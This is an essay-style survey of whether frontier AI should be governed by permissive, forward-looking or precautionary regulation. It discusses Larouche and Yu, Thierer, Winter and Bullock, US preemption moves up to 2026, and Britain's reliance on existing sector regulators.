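# Permissive and forward-looking regulation of AI, and its trade-offs against precaution

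## What "permissive", "forward-looking" and "precautionary" mean

Permissive regulation lets people build and sell a new technology without a public authority's prior approval, and deals with harm once there is evidence of it. Most products reach the market this way. Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Its strong form requires developers to show first that a product is acceptably safe, as drug companies must. Governments must now decide which approach, or what mixture of the two, suits artificial intelligence (AI).

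The disagreement is sharpest over the most capable AI models. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes two poles. At one, government would leave AI largely to "soft law", meaning standards and commitments that no court enforces. At the other, it would hold back the most advanced models until their developers could prove them safe. "Permissive and forward-looking" would fit several of the many proposals in between. The phrase is a description, not an established legal term, so two governments could use it for quite different laws.

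### The permissive and the protective approach

*Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) gives the fullest account of the permissive approach. It splits innovation into an invention, its diffusion (people decide one by one whether to adopt it) and its impact, which the state judges against public policy. Under a permissive approach, diffusion comes first, so inventors may offer their inventions to anyone who will take them, and the law presumes that the result is good for society until someone shows otherwise. Under what the paper calls the "protective" approach, which is the strong form of precautionary regulation, an authority must find the impact acceptable before diffusion can start.

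Drugs are their main example of protection. A firm with a new drug runs laboratory studies, animal studies and human trials, often over many years and at enormous cost. It then has to convince the regulator that the drug is safe and effective, and that the factory can make it to a consistent quality. The law also has to define "drug", because the approval requirement is an exception to a general freedom to sell things, and firms spend heavily on lawyers to get their products classified in the way that suits them. Digital services are their example of permission. A social network could launch without any authority's approval, so the law didn't have to define "social network".

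| | Protective approach (drugs) | Permissive approach (digital services) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting presumption | The risk is significant | The risk is acceptable |
| Market access | Only after authorisation, on set criteria | Free, within general law |
| Evidence used | Prior testing and assumed uses | Data from actual use |
| Surveillance after release | Monitoring, recalls, withdrawal, civil liability | The same tools, though with weaker liability for digital services |
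| Limits | Authorities know less than firms do; approval does not guarantee demand | Risk can build up over time; needs a competitive market |

A drug regulator depends on the applicant for nearly all the relevant information and starts learning about the product years after the applicant did. Approval is also little evidence that anyone wants the product. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, but insurers and doctors hesitated, and the manufacturer dropped it in 2024.

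Larouche and Yu worry that permissive regulation is prone to "risk creep", in which a run of small innovations, each apparently harmless, can carry a sector to a point where a relaxed attitude to risk no longer makes sense. They think digital services reached that point in the 2010s. Social networks developed under an approach that had suited personal computers well enough, and by the time legislators took the damage to privacy, children and civic life seriously, that approach had become part of the industry's culture. Permissive regulation also needs competition, which is easier to overlook. It relies partly on users' choices as evidence about a product, and those choices are informative only if users can choose another product instead. Where one firm dominates and the offer is take it or leave it, a permissive regime loses some of that evidence.

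The authors acknowledge that both approaches are "idealized" models, and real regimes are less tidy. They still maintain that a given invention must fall under one approach or the other, never both. Their own account of the EU's AI Act makes that hard to defend. A company selling a "high-risk" AI system in Europe needs no marketing authorisation, but before the sale it must put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The authors class this as a third approach. It seems simpler to treat permission and protection as two ends of a scale.

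### What a permissive regime commits a government to

A government that adopts a permissive regime gives up the power to refuse a product in advance. Contract, competition and consumer law still apply, as do fundamental rights and general safety and environmental rules. The policy writer Adam Thierer uses "permissionless innovation" to name the view that experimentation should be allowed by default. Larouche and Yu call the phrase an overstatement because these general laws remain in force.

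How far general law can cover new technologies is an old dispute. In the 1990s the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses did. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied that general law would not deal adequately with privacy or digital rights. Larouche and Yu think Easterbrook was proved right, because legislatures went on to pass few laws specific to the internet. That conclusion is slightly odd, because more laws may have been needed than were passed, and Larouche and Yu themselves treat social networks as the case where the relaxed approach was no longer adequate.

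The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop the product, usually the state but sometimes the people the product has hurt. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal portal, EUR-Lex, European consumers and their associations must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are the exceptions.

A permissive regime bases decisions on evidence from products already in use, so the government must fund monitoring to collect it. The regime also needs effective remedies, such as warnings, recalls, withdrawal from the market and damages. The state therefore has to do more after release than it does under a licensing regime. Monitoring of approved drugs is often limited because trials have already provided most of the evidence. Without trials, there is no such earlier check.

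A regime is "permissive" if firms can act without first getting approval. It can still have rules, liability and state capacity. "Light-touch" is a separate description, for a regime that imposes few or undemanding duties. In many jurisdictions, the regime for ordinary goods is permissive but fairly heavy. A manufacturer can usually start selling without anyone's approval, but it is strictly liable for defects, meaning that an injured customer need not prove fault. When many claimants sue together, damages can run into billions.

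Regulation of online platforms was at first both permissive and light. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gave platforms broad immunity for what their users post, and an EU directive of 2000 gave them similar protection. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 added substantial duties but did not require platforms to get approval before launch, so European law has become heavier while staying permissive. A rule can also require prior authorisation and still be light, for example if an agency grants the licence within a week for a small fee.

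The distinction affects how strongly the internet's history can count as evidence about permissive regulation. Larouche and Yu treat the platforms' immunity as a departure from the normal permissive design, in which the threat of being sued does much to keep inventors careful. The internet's successes therefore came from permission combined with an unusual exemption from liability, and its failures may be due as much to the exemption as to the permission.

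### Three senses of "forward-looking"

Anyone who regulates a new technology faces a timing problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody can predict the technology's effects well enough to regulate them, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is widely used and hard to change. "Forward-looking" regulation is meant to avoid this, but people use the term for at least three things: rules that still work after the technology changes, powers set up before they are needed, and rules against predicted risks.

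*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) examines how to write rules that survive technical change. The standard method is to regulate what a technology does without naming the technology. An emissions trading scheme, for instance, rewards a company for cutting carbon and lets the company choose how. Legislators can also set goals instead of detailed specifications, or add a sunset clause so that a law expires unless they renew it. Broad wording reduces legal certainty because it leaves more for agencies, courts and standards bodies to settle, and until they do, firms know less about what the law requires.

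Ojanen studied nine policy documents on the EU's AI Act, including the final text, and concluded that the Act became more future-proof where its drafters departed from technology-neutral wording, above all by adding provisions specifically for general-purpose models. This conclusion is about the Act's design, since the Act came into force only in August 2024 and there was little record yet of how well its rules would last.

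Preparing powers in advance is a different idea, and it leaves the content of the eventual rules largely open. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate it competently later. They reason that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal authorities takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. Such preparation is compatible with a permissive default, since products keep reaching the market in the meantime.

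In the remaining, more ambitious sense, legislators forecast a harm and write rules against it before it appears. Winter and Bullock are sceptical because, they argue, governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress tried to deal with home taping shortly before the personal computer made most of the law obsolete. They add that regulation is hard to change, so rules based on a wrong forecast can stay in force for a long time. They think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet holds up better. Two cases are weak evidence, and anyone who takes the "risk creep" of social networks seriously could dispute the second. Ojanen is closer to supporting anticipatory rules, arguing that AI poses emergent risks to fundamental rights that call for preventive measures, since purely reactive rules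 leave regulators addressing symptoms rather than causes.

A rule against a predicted risk conflicts with a permissive default if the prediction can hold up a release. Suppose a law bars the release of any model that might help someone make a pathogen until the developer has ruled out that possibility. The law acts on a forecast, without waiting for evidence from use, and puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it is precautionary in the strong sense. If legislators foresee the same danger but only require developers to report signs of it, the model can still be released and the state still has to make the case for stopping it. Winter and Bullock concede that some prediction is unavoidable, because nobody would build capacity for a technology they did not expect.

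### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the usual justification for acting before the evidence is complete. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) found no universally accepted definition of it, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, says there are more than twenty. The definitions differ over how bad a threat has to be, whether cost counts, and who has to prove what.

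The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a state may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The rule is modest because it does not require states to ban anything or change who bears the burden of proof.

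The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials may invoke it once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has not determined the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure they take must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and consistent with their treatment of similar cases. They must also weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops.

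Under these guidelines, deciding to do nothing can be a proper response, and so can a total ban in some cases. The Commission leaned towards protection in places. It said that public health outweighs economic considerations, that officials should take account of credible minority views among scientists, and that a measure stays in force for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high for society to bear.

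The European Commission described prior approval of drugs, pesticides and food additives as one way of applying the precautionary principle. Under prior approval, the legislator treats these substances as hazardous until the businesses that sell them have done the scientific work to show otherwise. But the Commission declined to make this reversal of the burden of proof a general rule, and left it to be decided case by case.

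Strong versions apply the reversal of the burden of proof generally, and they are older than the Rio Declaration. The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) requires anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and says the activity should not go ahead "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood". In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists agreed on another version at a conference that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) helped convene at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The threat need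 not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost.

The Wingspread group did not specify how much proof would be enough. Kaivanto identifies a "super-strong" version from 2002 that forbids the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this requires certainty, which is a higher standard than a criminal court needs to convict.

Critics of precaution often target this last version. Winter and Bullock call it bad policy, because every revolutionary technology carries some risk and a prohibition can do more harm than the danger it addresses. This is a good objection to the super-strong principle but a much weaker one to the Commission's version, which already requires officials to weigh the drawbacks of acting. Winter and Bullock accept that this kind of precaution might be compatible with their own proposal. According to EPRS,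 most experts do not think the precautionary principle calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

Weak precaution and a permissive default can therefore coexist in one legal system, as they do in the EU. Most goods go on sale there without approval, but the authorities may still intervene before proof of harm is complete. The two sometimes conflict, for instance when a regulator wants to withdraw a product on reasonable but inconclusive evidence and the manufacturer asks for more evidence. Strong precaution cannot coexist with a permissive default, because it removes the freedom to release products.

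The choice between permissive and precautionary regulation reflects a judgement about which mistakes are worse. A Type I error blocks or delays a technology that would have done good, and a Type II error lets through one that does harm. Permissive regimes accept some Type II errors to avoid Type I errors. Drug regulators do the opposite, and have had critics for it since at least 1973, when the economist Sam Peltzman argued that delays in approving drugs cost lives.

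A Type I error can occur without an official refusing anything, as when a firm drops a promising project because approval looks too expensive, or avoids a lawful activity because the law is ambiguous. Type I errors are also harder to see than Type II errors, because a harmful product on the market produces victims and complaints, while there is almost no evidence of a good product that never appeared. This favours the permissive side up to a point, since people tend to notice Type II errors and can then correct them, but the argument is much weaker where the harm is grave and permanent.

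Kaivanto points out that the harm done by a Type I error, or mistaken intervention, depends on the intervention. Holding a harmless model back for a month and banning it outright are both Type I errors, but the ban does much more harm.

### Why frontier models make the default harder to choose

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven in May 2026, and the list changes with every new generation. Legislators want a more stable definition, so most of them define the frontier by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set it ten times higher.

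Computation is only a proxy for capability. At least 30 models had crossed the EU's computation threshold by June 2025, some of which were not close to the state of the art by then, and a developer who trains more efficiently could build a very capable model below it. EU officials can also designate a model based on its capabilities, and Sexton would like American law to allow the same.

Breadth of use is one of several features of these models that make it difficult to pick a default. A drug trial works because the drug has a stated purpose and investigators can measure whether it serves it. The same frontier model may write software, look for holes in a computer network, tutor schoolchildren and help run a public service, and no trial covers all of that. Larouche and Yu expect prior testing to be even more cumbersome for AI than for drugs or airliners.

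Breadth is also awkward for the permissive side, because a general-purpose tool does not stay in lightly regulated sectors. The same authors cite the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software pushed the nose down. They see the crashes as an example of the software industry's habit of shipping first and fixing later, even in an industry where the law requires approval before flight. Their reading is plausible but incomplete. Congressional investigators also found failings in Boeing's management and in the aviation regulator, which had delegated too much of its authority to Boeing's engineers.

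Winter and Bullock write that AI systems may also have capabilities that "even the people who created them are initially unaware of", and Ojanen notes that larger models can behave in ways that nobody programmed. A certificate issued before release would cover only what the testers thought to look for. Under a permissive regime, the missing knowledge comes from the public's use of the model after release.

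Recall and withdrawal are central remedies in a permissive regime, but they fail for open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A court can still award damages against the developer, but the model stays in circulation. Prior authorisation is also weak here because it binds only developers within the state's reach, and weights published abroad are just as easy to download.

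Larouche and Yu conclude that neither approach is adequate for AI. They argue that the permissive approach had already reached its limits with social networks and that AI brings greater risks. The claim about greater risks is based more on analogy than on measurement, though the features just described lend it some support. Under the protective approach, they argue, authorities would lack the information to judge the models, and the procedures would not keep pace. Their alternative is "responsible innovation", in which firms and authorities discuss a technology's likely effects while the firm is still inventing it, and the firm builds the results into the design. This requires companies that will talk frankly and officials who know enough to follow, and they admit that neither is assured. It also doesn't settle the default, because if the talks end in disagreement, the law must still either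 let the developer release the model or stop it.

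## The case for relying on existing law

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that existing law should govern a new technology until someone shows that the law has failed. He normally sides with developers who want to release a model over officials who want to stop them. Scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute largely agree, and the US government began adopting much of this view as policy in 2025.

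### Thierer's argument

Thierer's essay for the Technology Liberation Front, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), starts from trial and error. Companies learn what is wrong with a product by building it, watching it fail and fixing it, so a rule that forbids the first attempt also prevents that learning. The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* adds that a precautionary regime unfairly treats an algorithm as guilty until proven innocent, a standard most people would reject for a human defendant. The comparison is not a strong one, because courts presume innocence when the state is about to punish someone, and making a company wait for a licence is not a punishment.

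The losses from waiting are a better argument. They are easy to overlook, so *Counterpoint*, an article in Communications of the ACM, tries to count them. It blames the US drug regulator's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, for up to 15,000 deaths. It also considers driverless cars, at a time when some 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads. A model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, estimated that a 5% regulatory delay would cause 15,500 extra deaths and a 25% delay 112,400. The model assumes that driverless cars will be far safer than human drivers, and regulators use much of the delay to find out whether that is true. Misoprostol is the stronger example because it did turn out to work.

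Thierer also doubts that regulators can see far enough ahead to write good rules. A precautionary rule may guard against a danger that never materialises, or miss a fault that nobody foresaw because it appears only in use. Rules also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once.

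Most of the harm that people fear from AI is already illegal. Someone who uses a chatbot to swindle pensioners, for example, has committed fraud. *Counterpoint* lists the law on defective products, torts (civil wrongs), contracts and class actions, along with the Federal Trade Commission's power to police unfair and deceptive practices. Specialist agencies cover health care, share trading and cars. Many medical products need approval before sale, whether or not they contain AI, so a government that relies on existing law also keeps a few precautionary regimes.

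*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) objects that the government is stretching laws written for other purposes and industries. It compares this to "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later feature harder to build, and calls for Congress to set up a new expert agency. Deloitte's figures support this argument as much as they support Thierer's. If agencies hardly ever update their rules, that is a reason both to hesitate before writing new ones and to doubt that the old ones fit AI.

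Thierer's remaining claim is that early rules protect companies already in the market, because start-ups, unlike large firms, cannot spread the cost of compliance. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar, 2026) cites California's privacy law, with an estimated compliance cost of $55 billion across 15,643 to 570,066 businesses. The average is therefore between about $96,000 and $3.5 million per business, a range too wide to show much more than that compliance is expensive. The claim is weaker for frontier models, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only above a threshold of computation that few start-ups will reach.

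### The internet precedent

Holders of this view usually point to the internet. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles. The private sector should lead, and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". Governments should also recognise what was unusual about the internet and help online trade work across borders. The reasoning, which was close to Thierer's, was that the technology was changing so fast that "government attempts to regulate are likely to be outmoded" before they took effect.

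The Framework was a statement of policy and created no rights or duties. President Clinton gave it practical effect by ordering the heads of federal agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). It was also less hands-off than its reputation suggests, since it called for government to protect privacy, prevent fraud and ensure competition, and supported new uniform rules for electronic contracts. For electronic payments, it recommended monitoring experiments case by case for the time being, but acknowledged that the market and self-regulation might not be enough in the long run.

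Congress had already supplied the other half of the precedent in 1996, when it passed Section 230. The law reversed a 1995 New York ruling that an online service that moderated its message boards could be liable for a user's libel, much as a newspaper would be. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and a service does not lose this protection by removing material in good faith. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state law, but federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply.

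The internet is an imperfect precedent for relying on existing law, because Congress shielded platforms from that law and the 1997 Framework called on governments to revise or scrap old rules that hindered online trade. Both reflect a preference for letting companies act before regulators do. R Street credits that preference with making American technology firms global powerhouses, and it may be partly right. But Europe differed from the United States in many ways besides regulation, and comparing the two economies cannot separate the causes.

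### The instruments

The most important instrument is to regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a model that helps radiologists read scans raises different questions from one that writes social media posts. It argues that putting both under one set of rules would be like regulating power stations and toasters together. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, makes the milder claim that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the frontier. Rules on use work well when the user is a hospital or a bank, which has a regulator and a reputation to lose. They do much less to stop an anonymous criminal, and in that case the developer may be the only party the government can reach before any harm is done.

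*Counterpoint* also recommends that any new rule pass a strict benefit-cost test. Thierer would require a technology's critics to prove the risk with proper analysis and to count the benefits that a restriction would forgo. That is reasonable for a mature product with an accident record. But the harms and benefits of a new model are both guesses, so a test that requires proof from only one side will nearly always rule out acting early.

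Soft law is supposed to fill the gap. Thierer's favourite example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He likes that it addresses new risks as they emerge instead of listing them all in advance. Officials can revise such a guide quickly, which is a drawback as well as an advantage. In 2025 the administration told NIST to remove the references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

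Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, addresses a problem specific to federations. A company that sells nationwide may have to comply with the laws of fifty states, and Marar notes that more than 20 states have already passed comprehensive privacy laws that differ from one another. Complying with the strictest law is not always enough, because the laws follow different models. Preemption is somewhat at odds with relying on existing law, since it stops states from enforcing some of the laws they have. Its effects also depend heavily on what, if anything, the federal government puts in their place.

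The last instrument limits developers' liability when someone else misuses their product. *Counterpoint* recommends that lawmakers "retain and expand" intermediaries' immunities for what third parties do. This is partly reasonable, because a toolmaker cannot supervise every customer. But Section 230 protects a platform that passes on what a user wrote, whereas a model writes the text or code itself. Immunity also removes part of the existing law that is supposed to make prior approval unnecessary.

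### From the moratorium to the March 2026 framework

The first big attempt at preemption failed. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The later Senate version would only have barred states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to the Insurance Journal (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the opposition, said the wording put $42 billion of broadband money at risk. Negotiators then tried to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounts, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

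Cantwell's own account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks of the right and left. The margin probably exaggerates the hostility to preemption, since a compromise had recently been under discussion, and Cantwell said that the vote left room for a federal framework. The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Their support is some evidence against the claim that regulation mainly protects incumbents, although fifty sets of rules can burden a large company as well as a small one.

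Three weeks later, the U.S. federal government published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which says that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. The plan tells agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding. It also orders a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations to ensure they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It describes the decision whether to publish a model's weights as "fundamentally up to the developer".

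The review of the Federal Trade Commission is hard to reconcile with Thierer's argument. The commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices is part of the existing law that is meant to make new laws unnecessary, and the plan proposed to use that power more sparingly. Other parts of the plan are more cautious than its slogans. It states that nobody understands well how frontier systems work internally, and it directs money to testing and to research on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does).

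In December 2025 President Trump returned to the states with Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so it works indirectly:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with federal policy.
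- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some of their remaining broadband money.
- Agencies must consider making other grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
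- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against that law, as the law firm Pillsbury reported.

The order also asked for draft legislation, and in March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Congress recommendations. It comes closer than any other official document to Thierer's position. It advises Congress not to set up a new federal agency to write rules for AI, and to rely instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also recommends that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection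 and children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

Under the framework, states also could not regulate AI development, "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalise developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Thierer welcomed the framework, and Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* reports that he contrasted its "try-first" approach with the "regulate-first" approach of a rival draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Her draft would also repeal Section 230, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

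Even this framework does not rely wholly on existing law. It asks Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to include features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. For frontier models, it asks only that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand them and make plans, in consultation with developers. Yet the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* expects preemption to fall especially on "matters involving large frontier AI labs and models". If Congress followed both recommendations literally, it would displace the state laws aimed at the most capable models without imposing any federal duty on their developers. Only general law would then apply to those models, and it would impose less liability for misuse than it does now.

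### What its holders say about frontier models

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Brookings' *Congress Must Pass a New Federal Law on AI Governance*. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) responded for Cato, welcoming action by Congress but withholding judgement on the details. She repeated four principles she had first published in 2023: checking whether existing rules already cover a concern, avoiding a patchwork of state laws, improving people's understanding of AI, and putting safeguards on the government's own use of it. She wrote that claiming to know in 2026 where AI is going is like claiming in 1996 to know where the internet was going. She was open to narrow rules on specific problems such as cybersecurity.

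By the autumn, Cato's writers were discussing what kind of federal statute they could accept. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) said that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided it preempted state law. After the midterm elections, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) noted that many members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto. He saw an opening for a light-touch law that dealt with "core concerns". In the *Washington Examiner*, Londono explained that a light touch means avoiding "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits, rather than doing nothing.

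This is some distance from leaving everything to existing law, but it does not amount to support for precaution. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, answered fears of catastrophe by arguing that society has found better ways to balance risks than shutting innovation down. When the administration made Anthropic withdraw a frontier model in June 2026, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the "escalation of government intervention", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). A voluntary federal review of new models, based on classified benchmarks, began that month. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that the review could become a gatekeeper that favours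 incumbents. This is a stronger argument about incumbency than the one about compliance costs, because it still applies when small firms are exempt.

### Nuclear weapons and competitive markets

Winter and Bullock argue that support for this position usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubting that AI will become very powerful. They think the overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that reactors would have prevented, but nobody concludes from this that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important militarily as nuclear fission, some regulation is unavoidable, so anyone who rejects all regulation must expect AI to be much less important than that.

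*Counterpoint* offers evidence for their diagnosis. It describes "strong", self-directing AI as still far away, and its examples of AI at work are medical diagnosis, virtual assistants and a program that sorts restaurant photographs. A presumption in favour of release is easy to defend for products like these, but that doesn't mean it suits a system that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software.

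Thierer can reply that he never opposed precaution in every case. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, he accepts it as the right default for autonomous weapons. He also accepts that governments must limit nuclear and chemical technologies to some degree, even in civilian use, because they "can pose grave danger if misused". He says most AI is nothing like a hand grenade. This is a good answer for most AI, but the dispute over frontier models then depends on whether they are in fact dangerous enough to count as exceptions.

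He reserves the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", but it is unclear whether a harm must meet one of these criteria or several. If one is enough, a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe qualifies, and a precautionary rule for some frontier models would be consistent with his principles. If a harm must meet several, and critics have to prove that it does, the exception may not apply until after the first disaster. Winter and Bullock's objection is strongest against this second reading, because a government that waits for proof will still need time to prepare its response.

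Larouche and Yu's complaint that "permissionless" overstates the matter is easier to answer, because the disagreement is mostly about a label. Thierer agrees that his approach is "not synonymous with anarchy", and *Counterpoint* dismisses the idea that AI is unregulated. But this answer makes the defence of permissive policy depend on general law working well, which is a reason to be wary of the parts of the federal programme that would weaken enforcement or limit liability.

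Their other condition, a competitive market, is more contested. Marar argues that AI markets are "dynamic and competitive" and that partnerships between start-ups and large technology companies lower the barriers to entry, because the large companies contribute capital, infrastructure and users. These partnerships could equally suggest that start-ups cannot get far without a large company's help. The Cato Institute, in its comment on the March 2026 framework, says that newcomers can't train models as quickly as the biggest labs, which have a "data moat". As a remedy, it proposes that Congress declare training on copyrighted material lawful, which would help entrants but would not give them the incumbents' computing power.

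Competition is also a weaker safeguard here than for ordinary products. A customer who sees that a model writes bad code can switch to another, but has little reason to switch because a stranger used the model to break into a hospital's network. Even a highly competitive market would therefore produce little evidence about harm to outsiders, which is the kind that worries people most about frontier models.

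## The case for supervised experiment: sector regulators, promotion laws and sandboxes

Thierer and the Cato writers would let AI onto the market and leave companies, customers and courts to learn from what happens. A related position also allows AI by default but gives the government a larger role in learning from it. Existing regulators watch how AI behaves in their own industries. If an old rule blocks a promising product, they can lift it for a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. If the trial goes well, the government can change the rule for everyone. Britain has relied on its existing regulators since 2023, Japan passed a law to promote AI in 2025, and Utah and Texas have set up sandboxes.

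### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 ministers published a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which declined to create an AI regulator. It asked those that already existed, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, to apply five principles in their own fields. Nuthi, in *An Overview of the UK’s New Approach to AI*, summarises them for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank:

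- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust.
- Companies should disclose enough about a system for a regulator to judge it.
- Systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- Someone must be accountable for what a system does.
- People must have a way to contest a harmful outcome and obtain redress.

The principles created no new legal duties. Regulators could apply them as they saw fit, although the UK government might later require regulators to have "due regard" to them. Like the James Madison Institute, ministers reasoned that risk depends on use, so the regulator that knows an industry should decide how much care is needed there. In its announcement, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, the government also promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

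General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they belong to no industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the white paper called specific action on them "premature". Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a parliamentary committee on AI, predicted that the sector regulators would engage in "toothless exhortation" and that AI development would not be regulated at all.

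He was largely right about development, and the sector regulators have struggled too. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly, and several told Parliament in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer co-operation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate it. The committee also found that developers can too easily pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and that those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

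*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contained a more damaging finding for an approach justified by what regulators learn from it. It listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the British framework. The white paper had promised central monitoring and a register of AI risks, but regulators can't learn much from failures that nobody has to report.

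### The postponed AI bill

MPs had asked for a narrow AI law as early as August 2023. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, they warned that if the law missed that November's King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, an election would delay it to the end of 2025. Parliament had still not passed such a law by then.

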